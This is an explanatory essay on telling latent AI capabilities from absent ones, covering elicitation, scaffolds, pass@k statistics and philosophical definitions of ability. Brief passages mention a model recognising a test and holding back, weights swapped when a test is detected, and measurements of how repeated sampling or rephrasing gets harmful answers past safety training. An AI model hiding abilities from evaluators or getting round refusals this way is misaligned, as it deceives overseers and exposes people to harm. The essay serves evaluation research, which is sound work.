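# Latent and absent capabilities in AI models, and which sudden successes can be detected in advance

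## Why a failed test does not show that an ability is missing

Capability evaluation means finding out what an AI model can do and, in safety work, especially what harm it could help someone do. Assessors usually give the model a set of tasks and score the results. Suppose an assessor gives two models fifty attempts each at breaking into a practice server with a known flaw, and both fail every time. A week later, a user gets the first model to succeed by asking it to map the server and write out a plan before it touches anything. Nobody finds a prompt that helps the second model, which succeeds only after its developer trains it on new material for four months.

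Two models can get the same failing score on a test for different reasons. In the first, the capability is latent: the model can already produce the behaviour, given a stated budget of prompting, repeated tries or light training, but the ordinary test does not bring it out. In the second, the capability is absent, and no effort within that budget would produce it without something added from outside. Researchers call bringing out an ability that a model already has elicitation, as distinct from teaching it a new one. A more thorough search before release could reveal the first model's ability, but the same search would correctly find nothing in the second.

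Assessors want to know whether an ability is latent or absent because unlocking a latent ability takes far fewer resources than training a new one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 analysis by Epoch AI, estimated that some enhancements made after training improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. *The Elicitation Game* (2025), a study of models with deliberately hidden abilities, notes that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release. Almost anyone can get at a dangerous ability that needs only a well-chosen paragraph of instructions, but few can get at one that needs months of training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore uses elicitation experiments to judge a model against malicious actors with different levels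 of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, as it explains in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*.

Test results depend heavily on the particular examples and prompt, so it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a tester who tries by hand to find a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and fails, though an algorithm may still find one. Even so, treating every score of zero as a hidden ability would not help, because no model would ever pass.

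Models sometimes fail tests they have the ability to pass. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, and on one of them no leading model on the public leaderboard got beyond the first level. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels, with no change to the model itself, once the surrounding software let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a capability claim that omits how testers elicited the ability describes only a test configuration.

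### The working vocabulary

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, a token being a short word or a fragment of one. The weights are the numbers inside the function, often billions of them, which training adjusts. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining, and what they have at the end of it is a base model. (Some writers also use "base model" for whatever model sits inside a larger product. Here it has only the narrower meaning.)

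To answer a prompt, which is the text that a user or a program feeds in, software picks one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process is called sampling. Because the picks are partly random, the same prompt can lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random they are. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. A single failure at temperature zero therefore shows only that one of a vast number of possible answers was wrong.

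Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller and more selective set of examples. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model further on problems with checkable answers. The model makes attempts, an automatic checker (such as a program's test suite) marks them, and training makes attempts like those that passed more probable. The model therefore learns little from a problem where no attempt ever passes.

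A tool is an outside program that the model can call, such as a calculator or a web browser. A scaffold is the software around the model that supplies prompts, memory, tools and repeated calls. In a very simple scaffold described by METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a short prompt explains the situation, then the scaffold runs each of the model's replies as a command and returns the output to the model. In METR's most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

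METR ran these scaffolds on 195 moderately easy tasks and found that GPT-4's score could change greatly without a new pretraining run. With simple scaffolding, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI had trained further succeeded on 30%. The elaborate scaffold raised this to 38%, though that gain was within the margin of error. METR acknowledged that it had spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, so that model's low score may also be partly due to poor elicitation.

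Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that made five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. Of the 445 attempts, 62.2% passed, which is the pass@1 score. But the assistant solved 70 of the 89 tasks at least once, so its pass@5 was 78.7%. It never solved the other 19, but five attempts are too few to tell whether it lacks the ability to solve them. If it could solve a task once in a hundred tries, it would still fail five times in a row about 95% of the time.

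Tests also limit the length of each attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than published evaluations usually allow, let them resubmit answers, and counted a task as solved if any submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, going from the typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 percentage points on average. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million added about as much. On HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning, the extra tokens added almost nothing. This could be because the models have a real limit or because the procedure failed to draw the ability out, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. McFadyen and colleagues argue for reporting scores across the full range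 of token budgets, because scores at small budgets help in assessing misuse by people with few resources, and scores at large budgets help in assessing what a well-funded group could do.

### How addition can improve behind a score of zero

Even with the budget fixed, the way a test is scored can hide a developing ability. Adding long numbers is the standard example. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) listed skills that appeared only in larger models, including addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, where three-digit sums appeared at 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights) and four- to five-digit sums at 175 billion. Someone marking the sums only as right or wrong would have seen almost no correct answers from the smaller models, and then a jump in the larger ones.

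Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, showed how steady progress can produce that picture. Let p be the probability that a model gets any one digit right, and suppose that the digits are independent of each other. An answer of L digits is then entirely right with probability p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. The average number of wrong digits is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For a five-digit answer the two measures come apart like this:

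| Chance of getting each digit right | Digits right out of five, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 2 | 1% |
| 60% | 3 | 8% |
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 77% |

The model gets twice as many digits right in the second row as in the first, but on a strictly marked test of fifty sums, it would more likely than not score zero both times.

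Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but the real models behaved much as the formula predicts. They had the GPT-3 family add pairs of four-digit numbers and scored the same outputs in two ways. Under all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy seemed to jump in the larger models. Under token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or changed to reach the correct answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they tested the models on more sums, even the smallest scored above chance under all-or-nothing scoring. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions, and some of the reported zeros arose this way.

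Much stronger models still make mistakes in addition. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested leading models of 2025 on sums of up to 100 digits and found that accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that worked without running code. Many errors came from columns that add up to exactly 9 or 10, where the model carried a one when it should not have, or failed to carry one when it should have. These slips looked largely independent, so the probability of a correct answer to a sum with n such columns is (1 − p)^n, where p is now the chance of a slip. With a 5% slip rate and twenty such columns, the chance of a correct answer is 36%. A model with that slip rate would fail most of these sums, although it plainly has most of the ability that addition requires.

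Partial credit depends on what the scorer counts as nearly right. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* observes that 376 seems a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. Counting wrong digits does not always match such judgments. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that for 4237 + 5487 = 9724, the answer 2724 is one token away from correct but off by 7,000. Conversely, Bie and colleagues found that models often shift one of the two numbers sideways before adding. This single mistake makes most of the digits wrong, so a digit count would give an almost correct procedure a very low score. Researchers still dispute whether such measures explain away sudden jumps in general.

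Many of the abilities that worry assessors have no obvious equivalent of scoring arithmetic digit by digit. CSET mentions a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours drawing up plans for biological attacks. It is far from clear what smooth, easily measured score could be given to such plans.

### Success that the measured model does not contain

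Even a good partial-credit score measures a model only as it stands. It can reveal abilities that the model already has, but some successes depend on something added later, such as a tool. In Bie and colleagues' results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell well short of full accuracy on long sums when it answered directly. It did far better when it was allowed to run code, because it usually wrote a short Python script and copied out the result. Its remaining mistakes came from not using the tool or from miscopying. Studying the digits in its unaided answers would not have predicted this improvement, because the Python interpreter now does the adding. An assessor who had thought of the tool could have run a different test beforehand, checking whether the model writes a correct one-line program and copies a long number accurately.

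The problem is worse for a successor model that does not yet exist, because it cannot be tested. Scoring a series of smaller models with partial credit may show a trend, but the trend may not be enough to predict what a particular new model will do. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) builds on a finding by Zhao and colleagues that, on many tasks, models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail entirely, depending on the random numbers used to start training. Larger models are more likely to be among those that succeed. For such tasks, a forecast based on smaller models would have to be a probability.

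### Six routes from failure to success

A model, or the line of models it belongs to, can go from failing a task to succeeding at it in these ways:

- More attempts: the model already produces a right answer now and then, and enough samples catch one.
- Unlocking something hidden: the ability is in the weights, behind a prompt, a setting or a trained-in refusal that ordinary tests do not get past.
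- Composition: the model has each of the skills that the task needs and chains them together for the first time.
- Further training: fine-tuning or reinforcement learning changes the weights, and either makes a rare behaviour common or adds a new one.
- Tools or other agents: a program, an information source or another model takes over part of the work.
- A new base model: the developer pretrains a successor, whose weights did not exist on the day of the test.

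Several of these tend to happen at once. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, published scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Changing the scaffold alone raised Astra's score by 37 points. Nobody could tell from GPT-5.5's 0.43% how much the same change would have raised its score.

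## What it means for a model to have a capability

AI researchers have no widely accepted definition of "capability". The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says this is partly because nobody observes a capability directly. Researchers see what a system produced and under what circumstances, and they form an impression of what it can do from many such observations.

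Cognitive scientists have a similar problem with people. Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, they have distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity is used on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model may be unable to answer in the format a psychological test requires but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. The book also warns that one success does not establish a capacity.

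### Succeeding when the model "tries"

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose a definition. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X were it to "try". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts their definition.

They start from a simpler definition, which they think most practitioners already use: a model can do X if there are some conditions in which it reliably does X. This definition works well for a model that fails under one prompt and passes under another, but it also counts coincidental success as a capability. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The chatbot gives the right answer without adding anything. Similarly, a model that has memorised a benchmark's answers scores highly without working them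 out.

The word "tried" excludes such cases, and it does not require the model to have wishes or intentions. Harding and Sharadin say a model tries to do X when aiming at X best explains its output. In their two-part test, the output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that does not. A model that is adding should give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when "plus" replaces the + sign. The chatbot that always outputs 57 fails the first part, and one that picks a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second. A model that answers 56 to every phrasing of 23 + 34, and 57 to every phrasing of 24 + 34, is trying to add but doing it badly.

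An evaluator following this definition runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards outputs that do not count as attempts, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under any one set of conditions. If few outputs remain, the evidence is weak. Researchers were already running checks of this kind, such as a 2019 study of BERT that Harding and Sharadin cite. BERT, an early language model, had scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples written to make the shortcuts fail.

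The test has gaps, which its proponents acknowledge. In translation, nearly any change to the input changes the correct output, so there may be no irrelevant details for a tester to vary. It is also unclear how much a tester must reword a question before a memorised answer stops helping. When a model's behaviour doesn't show whether it has the capability, evaluators may have to examine its internal workings.

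### Where the model ends

We have to decide what counts as the model before we can ask what it can do. Harding and Sharadin take the model to be its core function, which scores each possible next token. They treat the software that splits text into tokens, the sampling procedure, the prompt, any content filter and the scaffold as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone is inspecting a vase.

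They admit that this is largely a convention. Their rule is that a feature can count as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed in every test, and they accept that a very complex scaffold may amount to a new model. The convention matters for results like GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, where changing the scaffold raised the score sharply. If the model is the core function, both scores belong to one model and the higher one is the better guide to its abilities, but the lower one is more relevant to a customer who can only use the standard scaffold.

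On this view, fine-tuning produces a different model because it changes the weights. Taken strictly, this means no fine-tuning experiment could show what the original model could do. Harding and Sharadin soften this in a footnote, where they say that if a model can be trained to do X with very little computing power compared with its original training, that is indirect evidence that it could already do X. Any definition of latent capability that allows light training relies on this inference. Harding and Sharadin also suggest that the amount of computing power needed might measure how difficult an ability is to elicit.

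Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) make a stricter distinction in *The Master Key Hypothesis*. They call a capability latent if prompting or steering can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Steering means shifting the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs, without changing its weights. They compared the internal activity of a small Qwen3 model before and after further training, and used the difference to steer the base version of a larger one. The larger model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, compared with 67.8% for its own further-trained version. An evaluator who saw only the improvement from 61.1% to 67.8% might have concluded that training had taught the model some mathematics, but the steered base model did at least as well without any further training of its own.

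### What philosophers already knew about abilities

Philosophers have debated definitions of this form for over a century. In the simple version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. A good golfer who misses an easy putt is a counterexample, because she tried and failed but presumably has the ability. Harding and Sharadin's "reliably" allows for such misses. So does the philosopher Romy Jaster's proposal, which requires success in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which the person intends to act.

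The encyclopedia also distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve. She has the specific ability only when she is at the service line with everything she needs. Most disputes over failed evaluations are about whether a failure in specific circumstances is evidence about the general ability.

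Some philosophers treat an ability as a kind of disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which exists even if nobody ever strikes the glass. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this approach inherits some of the older definition's problems. The literature on dispositions is still useful here because it catalogues ways a test can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a fragile glass stuffed with packing material, which would not break if struck because the packing masks its fragility. Harding and Sharadin treat a perfect content filter the same way. The model keeps its general ability to produce the harmful text, but the filtered product lacks the specific ability to do so.

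Another case is a live electrical wire attached to a device that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire dead just before contact. Philosophers call such a device a fink. A company would create a close equivalent if it switched to a weaker set of weights whenever it detected a test. A model that recognises a test and holds back is more like the packed glass, since its weights do not change.

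The device can also work in reverse and make a dead wire live at the moment of contact. Similarly, heavy fine-tuning meant to find an ability in a model may create it. David Lewis handled the wire case by asking what would happen if the wire kept its relevant internal property throughout the test. For a model, that would mean freezing the weights. An evaluator who fine-tunes instead has to keep the training light enough that it could not plausibly have taught the ability from scratch.

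### Four hard cases

Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM could write any text that a language model writes, but few people would say it can do arithmetic or draft contracts. The conditional definition doesn't credit it with these capabilities either, because its output does not depend on the question and it almost never succeeds.

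A lucky guess shows ability only in a weak sense. Anyone who rolls a six was able to roll a six, but philosophers distinguish this simple ability from an intentional one, which requires some control over the result. A tester can expose guessing on multiple-choice questions by rewording them and shuffling the options. It is harder to judge a model that solves a hard problem once in ten thousand samples. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds on the success rate. Below the first, which is tiny, success is practically impossible. Above the second, which is meant to separate stable capability from lucky guesses, the model is reliable. Between the two, the success rate alone cannot distinguish a fluke from a real method that the model seldom completes, so the tester has to check whether the approach used in the successful attempts still works when the details of the problem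 change.

Suppose a model can multiply two ten-digit numbers only with a calculator. Read literally, Harding and Sharadin's definition is too generous to this model. It requires only that the model succeed under some set of background conditions, and those conditions include tools, so the model would get credit for anything its tools can do. It is better to separate the ability to use a calculator, which the model has even when no calculator is available, from the ability to multiply the numbers itself, which it lacks. In the same way, a tennis player without a racquet still has the ability to play tennis. Philosophers similarly distinguish narrow abilities, which depend only on a thing's internal constitution, from wide ones, which also depend on its surroundings.

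Writers on AI safety call the tools and opportunities available to a system its affordances, and they differ on how affordances relate to capabilities. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats a system's capabilities as having an upper limit and says affordances partly determine how close the system can get to it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* describes a web browser as effectively expanding what a system can do. Either usage is reasonable if the writer makes clear whether a claim is about the model alone or the model with its tools.

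A model that refuses is the hardest case for the definition. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, partly to make them decline harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training changes how often a model tries to produce hate speech, for example, but mostly doesn't affect how well it succeeds when it tries. A small amount of fine-tuning or a cleverly written prompt can undo the refusals. But if the training worked perfectly and no prompt could ever make the model try, one would want to say that the ability was gone, though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

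The philosopher Keith Lehrer raised the same problem in 1968 with the example of a man who has a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but he is unable to choose to. One fix is to require that some action leading to the result be practically available. Harding and Sharadin suggest that, for a model that only writes text, how available an action is depends on how likely the model is to produce text that carries it out. So even a definition based on trying has to specify how likely that text must be.

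### Why nonzero probability is too weak

A probability above zero is too weak a test of whether a model can produce a text, because nearly every text passes it. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If z_i is the score of token i, the token's probability is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j. Since e raised to any finite power is positive, every token has some chance of coming next, so the model has some chance of producing any text that fits within the length limit.

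A model's support is the set of outputs with nonzero probability. In this strict sense, UNIFORM's support includes a correct answer to every question that has a short one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM would produce a particular 20-token answer about once in 10^94 attempts. Strict support can also change for trivial reasons. Many samplers set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero, and changing the cutoff changes the support without changing the weights.

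Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, use a threshold ε instead of zero. Let s(x) be the probability that one sampled answer to question x is correct, counting all the different ways of being correct together. The question is accessible at threshold ε if s(x) > ε. Training can then make a question accessible by raising s(x) above ε, even though the strict support stays the same, as it does in the idealised form of reinforcement learning they analyse.

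Evaluators can only estimate s(x) from samples. If they draw n samples, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)^n, so they will usually miss successes much rarer than one in n. After 8,192 failures in a row, they still cannot rule out a success rate as high as 3.7 in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level.

### Accessible support and its four regimes

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce under finite budgets. These budgets cover sampling, search, training and how far training may move the model from where it began. They call further training elicitation if it makes behaviours inside this set more reliable, and capability creation (in plainer terms, teaching) if it changes the set itself. They offer the idea as an aid to diagnosis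 and do not claim that there is a single correct way to estimate the set.

One scheme divides target behaviours into four regimes. In the easiest, the base model already produces the behaviour often, and the training data contains many demonstrations of it. Keeping to a requested format is a typical example. Fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning may look similar here, because both make the model more consistent at something it already does.

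In the second regime the behaviour is in the rare tail: it is missing from the first attempt but turns up among many. Training can make such a behaviour common quite suddenly. Li and Liu consider reinforcement learning with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. For a right answer a and a wrong answer b, the ideal result of training is

log(new probability of a / new probability of b) = log(old probability of a / old probability of b) + (reward of a − reward of b) / β.

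If the correct answer starts out a thousand times less likely than the wrong one, the first term on the right-hand side is −6.9. With a reward term of 4, the correct answer is still 18 times less likely, but with a reward term of 9 it is 8 times more likely. The test score would jump, although training had only changed the odds between two answers the model could already give.

In the third regime, the capability is behind a barrier, and success depends on a series of unlikely or unstable intermediate steps, as in long proofs or multi-step work with tools. Suppose a task has thirty steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a billion runs. If a checker tests each step and the model can retry until it passes, the model needs an average of about sixty attempts across all thirty steps. This changes how the solution is generated without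 changing the model's weights. Li and Liu class such gains as discovery and attribute them more to the search, checking or tools than to the reward signal.

The fourth regime is unsupported behaviour, to which the base model gives no probability at all. Reinforcement learning has no successful attempts to reward, and ordinary fine-tuning has nothing to imitate unless somebody supplies new examples. Li and Liu add that "Unsupported does not mean impossible forever", since more data, stronger pretraining or a different architecture may make the behaviour possible. Taken literally, this regime is almost empty because, as they note, softmax hardly ever produces a true zero. It makes more sense to read "unsupported" as "too improbable to appear in any realistic number of runs". The line between the second and third regimes isn't fixed either, because someone who could run the model many billions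 of times would find the thirty-step solution by sampling alone.

### Latent and absent, relative to a budget

A capability is latent if ordinary tests do not show it but some procedure within a stated budget can elicit it from the current weights at the required rate. It is absent if no procedure within that budget can. The budget has to cover the number and length of attempts, the work put into prompts, any light training, and any tools.

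It also has to cover some means of recognising a right answer. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, 500 samples will contain at least one success with a probability of over 99%, so a user with an automatic checker has a nearly reliable solver. But only about five of the 500 answers will be right, and the user may not know which ones without a checker.

The same ability can therefore be absent under one budget and latent under another. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly fail if given 100 attempts and succeed if given 100,000. If the budget allowed unlimited training, almost everything would be latent. Is the distinction arbitrary if it depends on which budget the evaluator chooses?

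Once the evaluator chooses a budget, the model's weights determine whether it has the capability. Some philosophers similarly specify the packed glass's disposition more exactly, saying that the glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing. Fragility is a real property even though a hammer breaks more things than a spoon. The choice of budget isn't arbitrary either, since evaluators can match it to the attacker they have in mind, as AISI does. Better still, they can report the smallest budget at which the behaviour appeared and let readers set a threshold that fits their own concerns.

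This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. There is no agreed way to compare the effort of a thousand samples, an ingenious prompt and an hour of fine-tuning, so it may be unclear which of two abilities is harder to elicit. One well-checked procedure that works is enough to show that an ability is latent, but showing that it is absent requires ruling out every procedure within the budget, including those nobody has thought of. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on a system's capabilities. It notes that, for misuse, evaluators need only consider what humans can elicit. But an AI system acting on its own might use abilities that its evaluators never found, in which case a budget based on human effort could be too small.

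### The argument that measurement cannot anticipate some successes

It is tempting to go from these definitions to a strong claim about forecasting. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A measurement of a model registers only what its present weights produce under the conditions of the test.
2. Some routes to success add something that is in neither the weights nor the conditions, such as new training data, a tool or a new base model.
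3. The added ingredient leaves no trace in anything that can be measured now.
4. Therefore, measuring the present model cannot anticipate success by those routes.

The first premise is close to true by definition, though test conditions can be broad and may include tools and light training. The second is clearly true of a new base model. It is more debatable for further training, which may only strengthen capabilities the model already had.

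The third premise is the weak one, and people who make this argument informally tend to leave it out. Without it, the first two premises show only that the tester does not observe the later success itself. A test can still help predict a success, as a barometer helps people forecast rain. For example, a tester can check whether a model is ready to use a tool, such as Python for long sums, before it has the tool. Before the model gets a confidential document, a tester can check how well it uses similar documents.

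Such traces may still be too faint to be much use. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that when a system has some of the component skills for a dangerous task, it is hard to predict whether it could pick up the rest from material in its prompt. Even a system that narrowly fails on every component might manage the task with such material. With a new base model, any trace would have to come from a pattern across earlier models or from what is known about the planned training.

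## What repeated sampling can and cannot reveal

The simplest way for a model to go from failure to success is to try again. A model can fail a hundred times and succeed on the next attempt with the same weights, so evaluators can study this route on the model they already have. They need only basic probability to work out what a hundred failures rule out.

### From one problem to a benchmark

Suppose a model starts afresh on each attempt at a problem and succeeds with probability p. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

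pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, 164 hand-written programming problems. They counted a program as correct if it passed a set of automatic tests. For three of the problems they report the chance that a single sample passes: 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula turns these into very different prospects, shown here beside a problem that the model can never solve:

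| Success rate p | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For a set of problems, pass@k is the average of the individual problems' pass@k values. Codex's average rose from 28.8% with one sample per problem to 70.2% with 100.

That average does not show which problems the model cannot solve. Suppose a model has a pass@100 of 50% on a hundred problems. It might solve fifty of them every time and the other fifty never. Or it might have a 0.7% chance on every problem, in which case each run of the test would leave a different half unsolved. Raising k to 1,000 separates these two models, because the first stays at 50% and the second reaches 99.9%. But a model that always solves fifty problems and solves the rest once in ten million attempts would still score about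 50%, like the first.

Real benchmarks contain problems of varying difficulty, and the hardest come to dominate the average as k grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated attempts by the Pythia family of open models to solve 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to get several well-known models to comply with 159 harmful requests. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with k, as the formula requires. The average over all problems usually improved much more slowly, following a power of k.

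The average share of problems still unsolved can fall slowly even though each problem's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially. If the problems' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share unsolved after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k, which equals 1/(k + 1). That is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99, whereas a single problem with a success rate of one half has only a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after 9. The average falls slowly because a small group of very hard problems remains after the easier ones are solved. Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception that fits this explanation. Every harmful request got through its safeguards within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no such group, and the share of requests still blocked fell faster than a power law.

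*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting pass@k at large k from a small number of samples. The method fits a smooth distribution to the problems' success rates and uses most of its samples on the problems that look hardest. Its predictions were closer to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem than the predictions from the usual straight-line fit, which often gave pass rates above 100%.

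Kazdan and colleagues' method assumes that every success rate lies strictly between 0 and 1. A curve fitted this way always climbs toward 100% as the number of samples, k, grows, so it can never identify a problem that the model cannot solve. They note that they could not measure success rates below about one in 10,000, which limits how far they could test the forecasts.

### Estimating pass@k from samples

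An evaluator could estimate pass@k by making exactly k attempts at each problem and recording whether any succeeded, but the result would be noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of samples, n, count the correct ones, c, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. They used 200 samples per problem and values of k up to 100.

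If one sample in 200 is correct, half of all possible groups of 100 include it, so the combinatorial estimate of pass@100 is 50%. Putting 1/200 into the original formula as the success rate gives 39%. This second method gives estimates that are too low on average because the function (1 − p)^k is convex, so random errors in the estimate of p raise the average estimated chance of failure. The combinatorial formula has no such bias. If none of the samples is correct, however, both methods return zero for every k, and the evaluator needs a different calculation.

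### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose all k attempts fail. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^k. By convention, statisticians reject any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time, so the largest p they cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)^k = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives k × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/k, a result called the rule of three.

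| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

After 128 failures, p could still be as high as 0.023. At that rate, a second batch of 128 attempts would contain at least one success 95% of the time. By the same equation, an evaluator needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing a success that occurs once in a million attempts.

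An evaluator who wants to rule out a success by some user therefore has to make far more attempts than the user will. To show that someone with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the evaluator must show that p, the chance of success on each attempt, is no higher than about 0.0005. That takes about 5,800 failures in a row.

Pooling the failures from many tasks doesn't solve the problem. If a model fails 50 times on each of 100 tasks, the 5,000 failures put its average success rate below about 0.06%. But the model could still solve one of those tasks nearly 6% of the time and the others never.

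No finite number of failures brings the upper bound on the probability of the behaviour to zero, so failures cannot prove that the model is unable to produce it.

The bound applies only to the prompt and settings the evaluator used. For one mid-sized version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because a higher temperature produces more varied samples, which are more likely to include a correct one. A hundred failures at 0.2 would therefore be weaker evidence that the model lacks a capability than a hundred at 0.8.

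Wording can matter far more. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model rephrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models under test. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in a million samples, but would do so 19% of the time for one of the rephrasings. An evaluator could have collected a million refusals to the original question and learned almost nothing about how the model would respond to that rephrasing.

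### When a rare success counts

If a thousand attempts produce one apparent success, the evaluator has to decide whether it is real by considering how easily a wrong or lucky attempt could have passed.

Guessing inflates pass@k most on multiple-choice questions. With four options, a random guesser is right a quarter of the time, which gives a pass@10 of 94% and a pass@16 of 99%. Guessing can also inflate pass@k when there are many possible answers, if k is large. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, one random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, but a thousand guesses have a 63% chance of including the answer. Before treating successes as evidence of ability, an evaluator should calculate this guessing baseline and check that the model's success rate is clearly above it.

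Mistakes by the checker accumulate in the same way. Let f be the probability that it accepts a wrong answer. After k wrong answers, the probability of at least one false success is 1 − (1 − f)^k. If f is one in a thousand, a false success is almost certain after 10,000 wrong answers. The checker's error rate therefore has to be well below the success rate the evaluator hopes to detect.

Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models and used another language model to judge the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, the judge marked 1.6% of the answers as harmful. After 10,000 samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one answer that the judge marked as harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

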